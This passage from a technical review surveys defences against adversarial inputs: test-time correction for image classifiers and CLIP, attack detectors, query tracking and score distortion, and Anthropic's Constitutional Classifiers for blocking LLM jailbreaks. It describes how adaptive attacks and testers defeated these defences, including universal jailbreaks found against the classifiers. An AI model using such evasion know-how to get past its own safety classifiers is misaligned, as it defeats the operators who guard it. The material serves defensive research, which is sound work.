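where $A$ is an objective that should fall, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns $z$ to its permitted range. A PGD attack works in much the same way, but the attacker usually knows the correct label. Nobody knows it for a live input, so $A$ has to do without it.

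A common choice for $A$ is entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. If two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the entropy is 0.69, and moving them to 0.80 and 0.20 lowers it to 0.50. The step makes the network more confident but not necessarily correct, and if the attack has already put the wrong class ahead, it can make the network more confident in that class.

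The variable $z$ can be the input itself, a text prompt, the network's internal features or some of its parameters. Changing any of the first three leaves the stored weights untouched, so these options suit a frozen model. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares an image's features with those of 63 altered copies, finds the few directions in which they differ most, and takes one entropy step along those directions. Changing parameters requires at least a temporary copy of the network that the operator can modify.

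*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits one stored weight matrix before deployment so that attacked images produce a strong internal signal. When an image triggers the signal, the defence changes its pixels in three steps. Two move the image's features away from their current position, and one moves them towards those of clean images. These steps do not change the weights, but the initial edit rules the method out for a strictly frozen model.

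Adapting to each input does not make a defence the moving target that Goodfellow recommends, because the same fixed rule produces every correction.

### Nine defences re-tested

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides these defences into input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes parameters or internal features. Diffusion purifiers belong to the first group. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). The last column compares running time with that of the fixed network.

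| What the defence does for each input | Reported | Re-tested | Fixed network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the output of each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
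| Makes predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Lowers the attack score from a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Makes altered copies resemble each other more than other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise from ten noisy copies and averages the predictions | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

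Five of the defences protected a network that was already fairly robust. They lowered robust accuracy in four of those networks and left it unchanged in the fifth. Three of the drops were two points or less, so chance may explain part of them, but the detector-based defence lowered its network's robust accuracy by 5.5 points. The other four defences started from a weak network and raised its robust accuracy to at most 33.7%, well below what adversarial training achieves.

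No single attack worked best on all nine defences. Some of the original tests used AutoAttack to build examples against the network alone, then ran them on the network with its defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images in these tests were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the network alone. For the differential-equation defence, this lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

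The inventors of the layer-correcting defence argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of the defence's optimisation was too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues used an approximate gradient that treated the finished corrections as constants, and accuracy dropped from 34.5% to 5.6%. For the defence that makes two copies agree, they averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images from purification, to push each one towards a wrong label. The defence in the last row uses random noise but is differentiable throughout, so they attacked it directly and averaged the gradient over 200 runs.

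A defence that raises the network's confidence in its predicted class cannot correct a wrong prediction. It only flattens the loss, which disrupts attacks that rely on gradients or scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the network's accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

Croce and colleagues recommend that anyone testing such a defence should:

- transfer strong attacks from the bare network, including perturbations that failed there;
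- run query attacks on both versions and check that the defended one does better;
- attack the full defence with its real gradients where possible, and try several approximations where not;
- average over the defence's randomness, or fix the random numbers at each attack step;
- design an attack for the particular defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than an ordinary one.

They still consider adaptive defences a promising line of research. Their tests cover only bounded noise and so do not rule out a benefit against spatial or colour attacks.

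### Why the work moved to CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and another does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, CLIP picks the phrase whose features are most similar to the image's, so it can recognise classes without being trained specifically on them. Many other systems reuse the image encoder unchanged.

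In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) found that small perturbations generated by PGD, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, reduced CLIP's accuracy averaged over 13 datasets from 62.57% to 0.11%. The most robust of three adversarially fine-tuned versions was only 9.87% accurate under attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 37.93%. Fine-tuning on a small dataset partly explains the poor result, but adversarial training on the scale of CLIP's original training takes a great deal of compute.

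Run-time defences adapt to each input without retraining the network. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes three such methods. R-TPT changes the text prompt, TTC changes the image and AOM changes the image's features. Fu and Zhang describe prompt tuning as a change to the model's parameters, but it leaves both encoders' weights unchanged.

### ATAC

ATAC corrects an image's features without any gradient steps. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction. An attack tends to lose its effect when the image moves, so the features of the copies should lie closer to the truth. Let $f$ be the features of the image and $f_i$ those of copy $i$. The shifts and their average are

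$$d_i = f_i - f,\qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and replaces $f$ with $f + 7\bar d$, a point far beyond the average copy. The test is whether the mean cosine between the shifts and their average exceeds 0.85. An angle of 20° for every shift gives 0.94 and triggers the correction, and an angle of 45° gives 0.71 and does not. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would push the features away from the copies. Its explanation fits only the order given here.)

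Across the 13 datasets, ATAC had 80.94% accuracy under PGD and 60.20% on clean images. The best earlier run-time defence, R-TPT, had 33.05% under attack. Processing 1,000 images took 18 seconds with ATAC, 916 with R-TPT and under 4 with CLIP alone. But the 80.94% must overstate ATAC's robustness, because an attacker can always submit the unaltered image, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than accuracy on clean images.

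### Drift gating

Correcting every image damages clean ones, so *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) adds a gate that applies an existing defence only to suspicious images. TTC already had a gate based on faint random noise, which tends to move the features of attacked images less than those of clean ones. Malik and colleagues found that stronger noise instead moves the features of attacked images more, and separates the two groups more clearly. Their gate adds random noise of up to 24/255, measures how far the features move, and activates the defence if the distance exceeds 0.85.

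They tested the gate on eight datasets with a larger version of CLIP, whose clean accuracy was 76.1%. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD with a limit of 4/255.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TTC on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| TTC with its own gate | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with the drift gate | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM on every image | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| AOM with the drift gate | 72.9% | 72.6% |

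The gate left about 90% of clean images unchanged and needed one extra pass through the encoder. Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets, which may make these results look slightly better than they are, but TTC's gain on ImageNet and its variants was even larger. The gate also worked against other attack methods and with a limit of 8/255.

Experiments suggest that much of the protection does not come from optimisation. Adding strong random noise to every image, with no other defence, raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%. R-TPT reached 61.92% with prompt tuning, and its weighted vote over altered copies of each image reached 61.55% without it.

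### ReACT-CLIP

An operator does not know how strong the next attack will be, and a correction tuned for faint noise may be too weak for stronger noise. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, set the strength of the correction separately for each image. They add weak and then stronger random noise, measure how far the features move each time ($d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$), and compute

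$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

If the features move by 0.2 and then by 0.5, $r$ is 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.093. ReACT-CLIP makes ten copies of the image with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averages their features, and moves the image's features toward that average by twice the distance between them. It applies this correction only if $r$ plus a second score is at least 0.7. The second score measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly altered, which helps to detect weak attacks. The whole procedure takes 14 passes through the encoder and requires no gradients.

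The table shows average accuracy over 12 datasets under 10-step PGD.

| | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

On nine of these datasets, ReACT-CLIP also kept 57% to 61% accuracy under AutoAttack at all four limits. This is a large improvement over AOM, but the flat results need careful interpretation. An attacker allowed 16/255 can also use any perturbation of 1/255, so accuracy against the best attack within the larger limit cannot exceed 58.47%. A larger limit did not help the attacker here because every attack targeted CLIP without the defence. Larger changes are also easier to detect, and the gate caught 93.24% of attacks at 1/255 and at least 99.76% at the higher limits.

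### Accuracy that is too high

Malik and colleagues explain in *ReACT-CLIP* how a scoring error can inflate the results of defences that correct features. The error arises when the evaluation includes images that CLIP misclassified before the attack. PGD uses the correct label, supplied by the evaluator, to push an image's features away from the correct class. A defence that reverses this push and goes further can move them into that class, so the evaluator has in effect given the defence the correct label. A real attacker would have no reason to alter an image that CLIP already misclassifies.

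Suppose CLIP classifies 66 of 100 images correctly before any attack. The evaluator then attacks all 100, and the defended system correctly classifies 58 of those 66 and 22 of the 34 that CLIP originally got wrong.

| | CLIP was right (66 images) | CLIP was wrong (34 images) | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 58 correct | 22 correct | 80% |
| Attack only images CLIP gets right | 58 correct | 0 correct | 58% |

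The defence is the same in both rows, but the first makes a classifier with 66% clean accuracy look 80% accurate under attack.

With aggressive settings, the correction fixed about two thirds of CLIP's original mistakes after the images were attacked, and reported accuracy reached 85.3%, compared with 66.5% on clean images. The same correction fixed almost none of these mistakes when the images had not been attacked. At the published settings of Defend-CLIP, an earlier defence, the error in reported accuracy was smaller, at 0.5 to 4.5 points.

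Su and Balogh had noticed the same problem in ATAC. On Country211, a set of photographs labelled by country, ATAC scored 65.55% under attack but only 16.45% on clean images. They suspected that the attack was revealing the label, so they varied how much it could reveal. Across six datasets, ATAC averaged 81.36% under ordinary PGD. This rose to 88.74% when the perturbation limit was raised to 127.5/255, at which no classifier can be robust. It fell to 54.13% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer, and to 35.44% when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label. Su and Balogh write that accuracy under these last two attacks no longer exceeds clean accuracy, but on a dataset of textures ATAC still scored 49.73% under the early-stopped attack, against 38.46% on clean images.

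Even when a test attacks only the images that CLIP classifies correctly, a defence can score higher under attack than on clean images. The *ReACT-CLIP* tests follow this rule, yet AOM scored 55.10% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.26% under attack at 4/255, because it causes errors on many clean images that CLIP alone would classify correctly. A stricter rule would count an image as robust only if the defended system correctly classifies both the unaltered image and every attacked version.

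### Attackers who know the defence

Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC. Lure aligns the shifts of the five copies so that the correction switches on, while also raising the loss of the whole defended system. Avoid is meant to fool CLIP while keeping the correction off. On six datasets, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 76.67% under ordinary PGD to 24.25% under Avoid and 7.21% under Lure. TTC's fell from 16.46% to 1.28% under the stronger of two attacks designed for it.

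Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial and also count the attacker's extra computation as a benefit. But Lure took only about 0.65 seconds per image, which would deter few attackers.

*Backdoor as Probe* held up better in its own test. An attack that raised the edited network's loss while suppressing the warning signal lowered ImageNet accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. But the perturbation limit was only 1/255, and the attack did not follow the gradient through the three correction steps. Croce and colleagues' results suggest that an attack on the full procedure would lower accuracy further.

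The tests of T-VSS, drift gating and ReACT-CLIP use attacks built on undefended CLIP. An attacker who knew about ReACT-CLIP could average gradients over its random noise, as in the 2022 tests, or look for a perturbation that keeps the combined score below 0.7.

Adversarial training is still the stronger option for anyone who has the resources for it. Malik, Naseer and Khan report that DeltaCLIP-L, a version of CLIP adversarially trained on a very large dataset, averaged 49.86% accuracy under attack on their eight datasets. The model has no run-time defence, so this result does not depend on the attacker overlooking one. The comparison with 7.21% in the ATAC test is rough because the networks and datasets differ. Drift gating would add nothing to such a model, because strong noise no longer separates its attacked images from clean ones.

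### When the attacker may not know

The developers of these defences reply that many real attackers download a public model such as CLIP, build their attack on it and never learn what an operator has added. This assumption is reasonable when someone sends the same altered images to many services, hoping to get past any filter based on CLIP. An operator who keeps the defence private could then benefit a great deal, and a gate such as Malik and colleagues' would do little harm to performance on clean images.

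An attacker's ignorance of the defence offers less protection if the attacker can query the service repeatedly. The RayS attack needs only the predicted labels, and Croce and colleagues gave it 10,000 queries per image. It searches using the deployed system's outputs, which already reflect the defence, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defence exists. An operator who relies on the attacker's ignorance therefore also has to limit repeated queries.

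The assumption fails if the defence ships in a phone app or a standard software package, where attackers can inspect it. Even if the choice of defence is private, attackers may guess it easily, because there are only a few well-known methods and the code for ReACT-CLIP is public. An attacker could build one image that defeats several of them, then submit it once.

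## Can attacks be detected or blocked instead of corrected?

A detector can reject an attacked input without working out what the original showed. For small perturbations, this makes detection only modestly easier than correction, and many published detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them. Detection is more useful for a service that can monitor a series of queries, refuse suspicious ones with little harm, and update its detector quickly. Companies now protect public language models this way.

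### DeepFense

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) described an early detector for image classifiers. Developers train several defender modules before deployment. In service, the modules run beside the unchanged classifier and check every input.

Most of the defenders are copies of the classifier, retrained so that images of the same class produce similar internal features. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $y$ its correct label and $C^i$ a central point for class $i$. Retraining adds a multiple of this term to the usual loss:

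$$\lVert C^{y}-f(x)\rVert_2^2-\sum_{i\neq y}\lVert C^{i}-f(x)\rVert_2^2+\sum_i\big(\lVert C^i\rVert_2-1\big)^2$$

The first part pulls an image's features towards the centre of its own class, and the second pushes them away from the other centres. The third keeps every centre at a length of about 1, because otherwise the centres could move apart without limit. If the classifier labels an image "3" but its features lie far from the centre for "3", the defender flags the image.

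The operator uses a setting called the security parameter to choose the distance beyond which a defender flags an image. A higher setting catches more attacks but rejects more clean images. DeepFense weights each flag by how reliable that defender has been, and raises the alarm if the combined chance of an attack reaches 50%. If two defenders flag an image and each one's flags are right 40% of the time, DeepFense puts that chance at $1-0.6^2=64\%$ and raises the alarm. One such flag would give only 40%, which is too low.

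Rouhani and colleagues trained DeepFense's defenders only on clean images, then tested them on MNIST's handwritten digits against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the defenders. With 16 defenders, DeepFense stopped 66% of attacks at a setting of 1% and 84% at 5%. MagNet, the purifier that did badly against adaptive forehead stickers, stopped 1%.

### How many alarms are false?

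Those detection rates came with many false alarms, and these matter more when attacks are rare. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share $D$ of attacks and a share $F$ of clean inputs, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

The table applies DeepFense's measured rates to a million images, of which one in 1,000 is an attack.

| Defenders and setting | Attacks stopped | Clean images rejected | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
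|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 defender, 1% | 43% | 2.9% | 430 | 28,971 | 98.5% |
| 16 defenders, 1% | 66% | 8.4% | 660 | 83,916 | 99.2% |
| 16 defenders, 5% | 84% | 27.6% | 840 | 275,724 | 99.7% |

Investigating 84,000 alarms to find 660 attacks would be impractical. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, DeepFense would have to reject no more than about 0.07% of clean images, less than a hundredth of its actual rate. Detection was also less accurate on colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't know about the defenders.

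### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Many failed even when the attacker was unaware of the defence. Tramèr (2021) gave a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

Suppose a detector is robust around a clean image $x$ up to a distance $\epsilon$. It labels $x$ correctly, and it either refuses or correctly labels every other image within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an attacked image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the classifier does the following:

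1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the detector refuses, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, where every label the detector gives is correct. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many for the same reason.

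A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One had a reported accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, when the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 papers included no tests against adaptive attacks, which is the most likely explanation for such high figures.

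The search in step 2 is far too slow to run for a real network, so the theorem shows only that a slow classifier would exist and doesn't prove the 12 claims false. Tramèr still doubts them because the slow classifier would need no more training data than the detector, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation does. The proof also requires a distance measure under which going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition, so the result does not extend to patch attacks.

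Detection still has some advantage, since a detector can handle perturbations about twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely, with one classifier having a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and one detector having 37% at 8/255.

### Tracking similar queries

Tramèr's argument concerns detectors that judge each image separately. An attacker who has no copy of the model usually needs thousands of queries to build one adversarial example, and most of those queries are slight variations of the same image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for signs of an attack in progress.

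*Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), made this fast enough for large services. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into short segments and turns each segment into a hash, a code that nobody can convert back into pixels. It uses a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. Rounding removes many small changes, so slightly different versions of an image share most of their hashes. Blacklight rejects a new query if its fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one.

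Blacklight detected most of the attacks tested after two to six queries, and the slowest to be detected took fewer than 40 on average. It compares queries from all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. The operator clears the stored fingerprints every day or two, which would let a patient attacker continue, but at five undetected queries a day, an attack that needs 5,000 would take almost three years.

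In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and Hooda (2023) adapted existing query attacks and raised their success against Blacklight and similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. An operator can respond by loosening the similarity threshold for flagging queries, but this also flags more harmless ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived formal upper limits on these defences' detection rates.

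Harmless queries can resemble each other, as when a security camera sends many nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) distinguishes such queries from attacks by also looking at the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the class probabilities follow a pattern over time. The camera's frames don't depend on the answers, so their class probabilities should show no such pattern.

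Their system uses a secret random element to collect similar queries, then checks the answers for this pattern. It detected all attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, while earlier systems detected 97% with a rate of 42%. It also withstood the adaptive method that had defeated Blacklight. However, a 6% rate would still produce many false alarms in a busy service, and other teams have yet to publish attacks designed for the system.

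### Altering the returned scores

An operator can also disrupt many query attacks by changing the scores the model returns for each class without changing the predicted label. These attacks use the scores to guide their search. The attacker makes a small change to the input, checks whether the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes has shrunk, and keeps the change if it has.

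An earlier defence, AAA, made the margin appear to grow where it was shrinking. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that an attacker could get around this by reversing direction whenever progress stopped. On one ImageNet classifier, this tactic reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), makes the reported margin jump between two branches. Let $L$ be the true margin, $\tau$ the length of an interval, $b$ the start of the interval that contains $L$, and $h$ a number between 0 and 1. DLD reports one of

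$$L_{\text{high}} = b+h\tau+(1-h)(L-b),\qquad L_{\text{low}} = b+h\tau-h(L-b)$$

DLD divides each interval into narrow strips that alternate between the two formulas. With the published settings of $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a true margin of 4.0 falls in a "low" strip, and DLD returns 0.6. If the attacker then finds a better image with a true margin of 3.0, that falls in a "high" strip, and DLD returns 3.9. The attacker sees the reported margin rise and discards the improvement. Reversing the search direction doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker cannot tell which formula produced a score.

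Fu and colleagues tested DLD on three ImageNet classifiers with Square Attack, the gradient-free method in AutoAttack, limited to 2,500 queries per image. They ran the standard attack and three adaptive versions, which reversed direction or sometimes accepted apparently worse images. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the four, measured on images that each classifier originally got right. RND, an older defence that adds random noise to the input, is shown at the stronger of its two settings.

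| Classifier | No defence | RND | AAA (newer version) | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

DLD did best on all three, and unlike RND it made no mistakes on clean images. However, the adaptive version that did most damage to DLD was a weak attack. WideResNet-50 kept 58.1% accuracy against it even without a defence, only 2.8 points less than with DLD. An attack built around DLD's published formula might do considerably better.

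Customers who use the scores also get a distorted measure of the model's confidence. If the scores are logits and only two classes matter, a reported margin of 0.6 instead of 4.0 lowers the apparent confidence from 98% to 65%. DLD has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label, such as RayS. Those attacks often need tens of thousands of similar queries, so query tracking could complement DLD. Neither measure stops a transfer attack, which may need only one query.

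### Constitutional Classifiers

Public language model services commonly use separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model replies. These classifiers mainly target *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to provide help it was trained to refuse. Unlike bounded perturbations, jailbreaks have no fixed size limit, so Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly.

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example prompts and replies, which are then translated, rephrased and combined with harmless material to train the classifiers. Developers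 can cover a new danger by changing the list and training new classifiers, without retraining the guarded model.

The input classifier checks the prompt. After every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, the output classifier updates its estimate of how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. With a threshold of 0.5 and estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it would stop at the second token, even though the third estimate is below the threshold. Training therefore gradually shifts to judging the classifier by its highest estimate so far, so that a brief false peak in a harmless reply counts as a serious mistake.

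Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype. None submitted a strategy that got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a real service.

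A later version was much more practical. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant increase, and it added 23.7% to the computation. The classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of human testing often quoted alongside these figures were spent attacking the earlier, impractical prototype.

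Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a public challenge held that February, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. It withstood their attacks for five days. Over the next two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

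### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes. First, a single classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. Second, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Third, the final system uses a *linear probe* for the first check. The probe is a weighted sum of values that the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra compute.

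The probe saves compute because it uses almost none itself and passes fewer exchanges to the second-stage classifier. Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the first two-stage design, the initial classifier used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of exchanges, for a total of $0.33+0.10=0.43$ units per exchange. The probe passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reported saving.

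The table compares the systems. A jailbreak is "serious" if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
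| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence for better robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, based on a single discovery in about 1,736 hours of testing. If it were no more robust than the 2025 design, the expected number of discoveries in the same number of queries would be 3.7, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

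Refusing 0.05% of traffic means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If ten of those exchanges were real jailbreak attempts, at least 490 of the refusals would be wrongful. DeepFense has the same problem, but here it is small enough for a public service to tolerate.

The probe doesn't change the model it guards, so it works with a frozen one. The operator needs access to the model's internal values, so a company that only rents the model can't use the probe. A probe trained for one model generally won't work on another.

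These results should not be extended to language-model guards in general. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Updating a guard from one example

An operator who expects some attacks to succeed can prepare to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a guard could learn from very few observed jailbreaks. The tests used six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each guarded by a separate classifier that checked prompts.

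The best method needed one successful example of each strategy. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the guard trained on these along with harmless prompts. The success rate then fell by 99.6% on average for the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the guard had not seen. Simple text filters also worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the variants.

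After training on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across old and new variants. Adding all the imitations reduced this to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the true increase may be larger because the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection.

The unseen variants were versions of strategies the guard had trained on, so the 93.6% does not measure how it would handle an entirely new strategy. The method also depends on somebody noticing a jailbreak after it succeeds. Peng and colleagues point out that quick updates are not enough if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. Quick updates suit cases where an attacker needs long or repeated access to do harm, because the operator then has time to respond.

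A guard that attackers will eventually get past is still worth having if the operator can replace it quickly. Retraining the main model could change its behaviour on every task, so the operator would have to test every task again. A new guard needs testing mainly for missed attacks and wrongful refusals. AutoAdvExBench showed that AI agents can break some published image defences for a few dollars, which makes quick replacement more important. Repeated alarms can also alert the operator to someone searching for a weakness before they find one.

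### What a refusal costs

Whether to refuse a flagged input depends on what happens next. Let $q$ be the chance that it really is an attack, $H$ the harm from acting on an attack and $C$ the cost of refusing. If acting on a clean input does no harm, refusing is better when

$$qH > C$$

In the DeepFense example with 16 defenders and the 1% setting, $q$ is about 0.8%, so refusing makes sense only if an attack does at least 128 times as much harm as a refusal. A website that checks identity photographs could easily meet that condition, because taking another picture takes the user a few seconds. A hospital could send flagged scans to a radiologist, but at DeepFense's false-alarm rate the radiologist would receive one in twelve clean scans.

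A moving car cannot decline to act. At 20 frames per second, a 0.05% false-alarm rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for five flagged frames in a row, but at 72 km/h it would travel 5 metres in that time, and false alarms may also occur in consecutive frames. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, which AD2's designers left to future work. If that response is to stop, anyone who can trigger the detector can stop the car in traffic without fooling the driving model.
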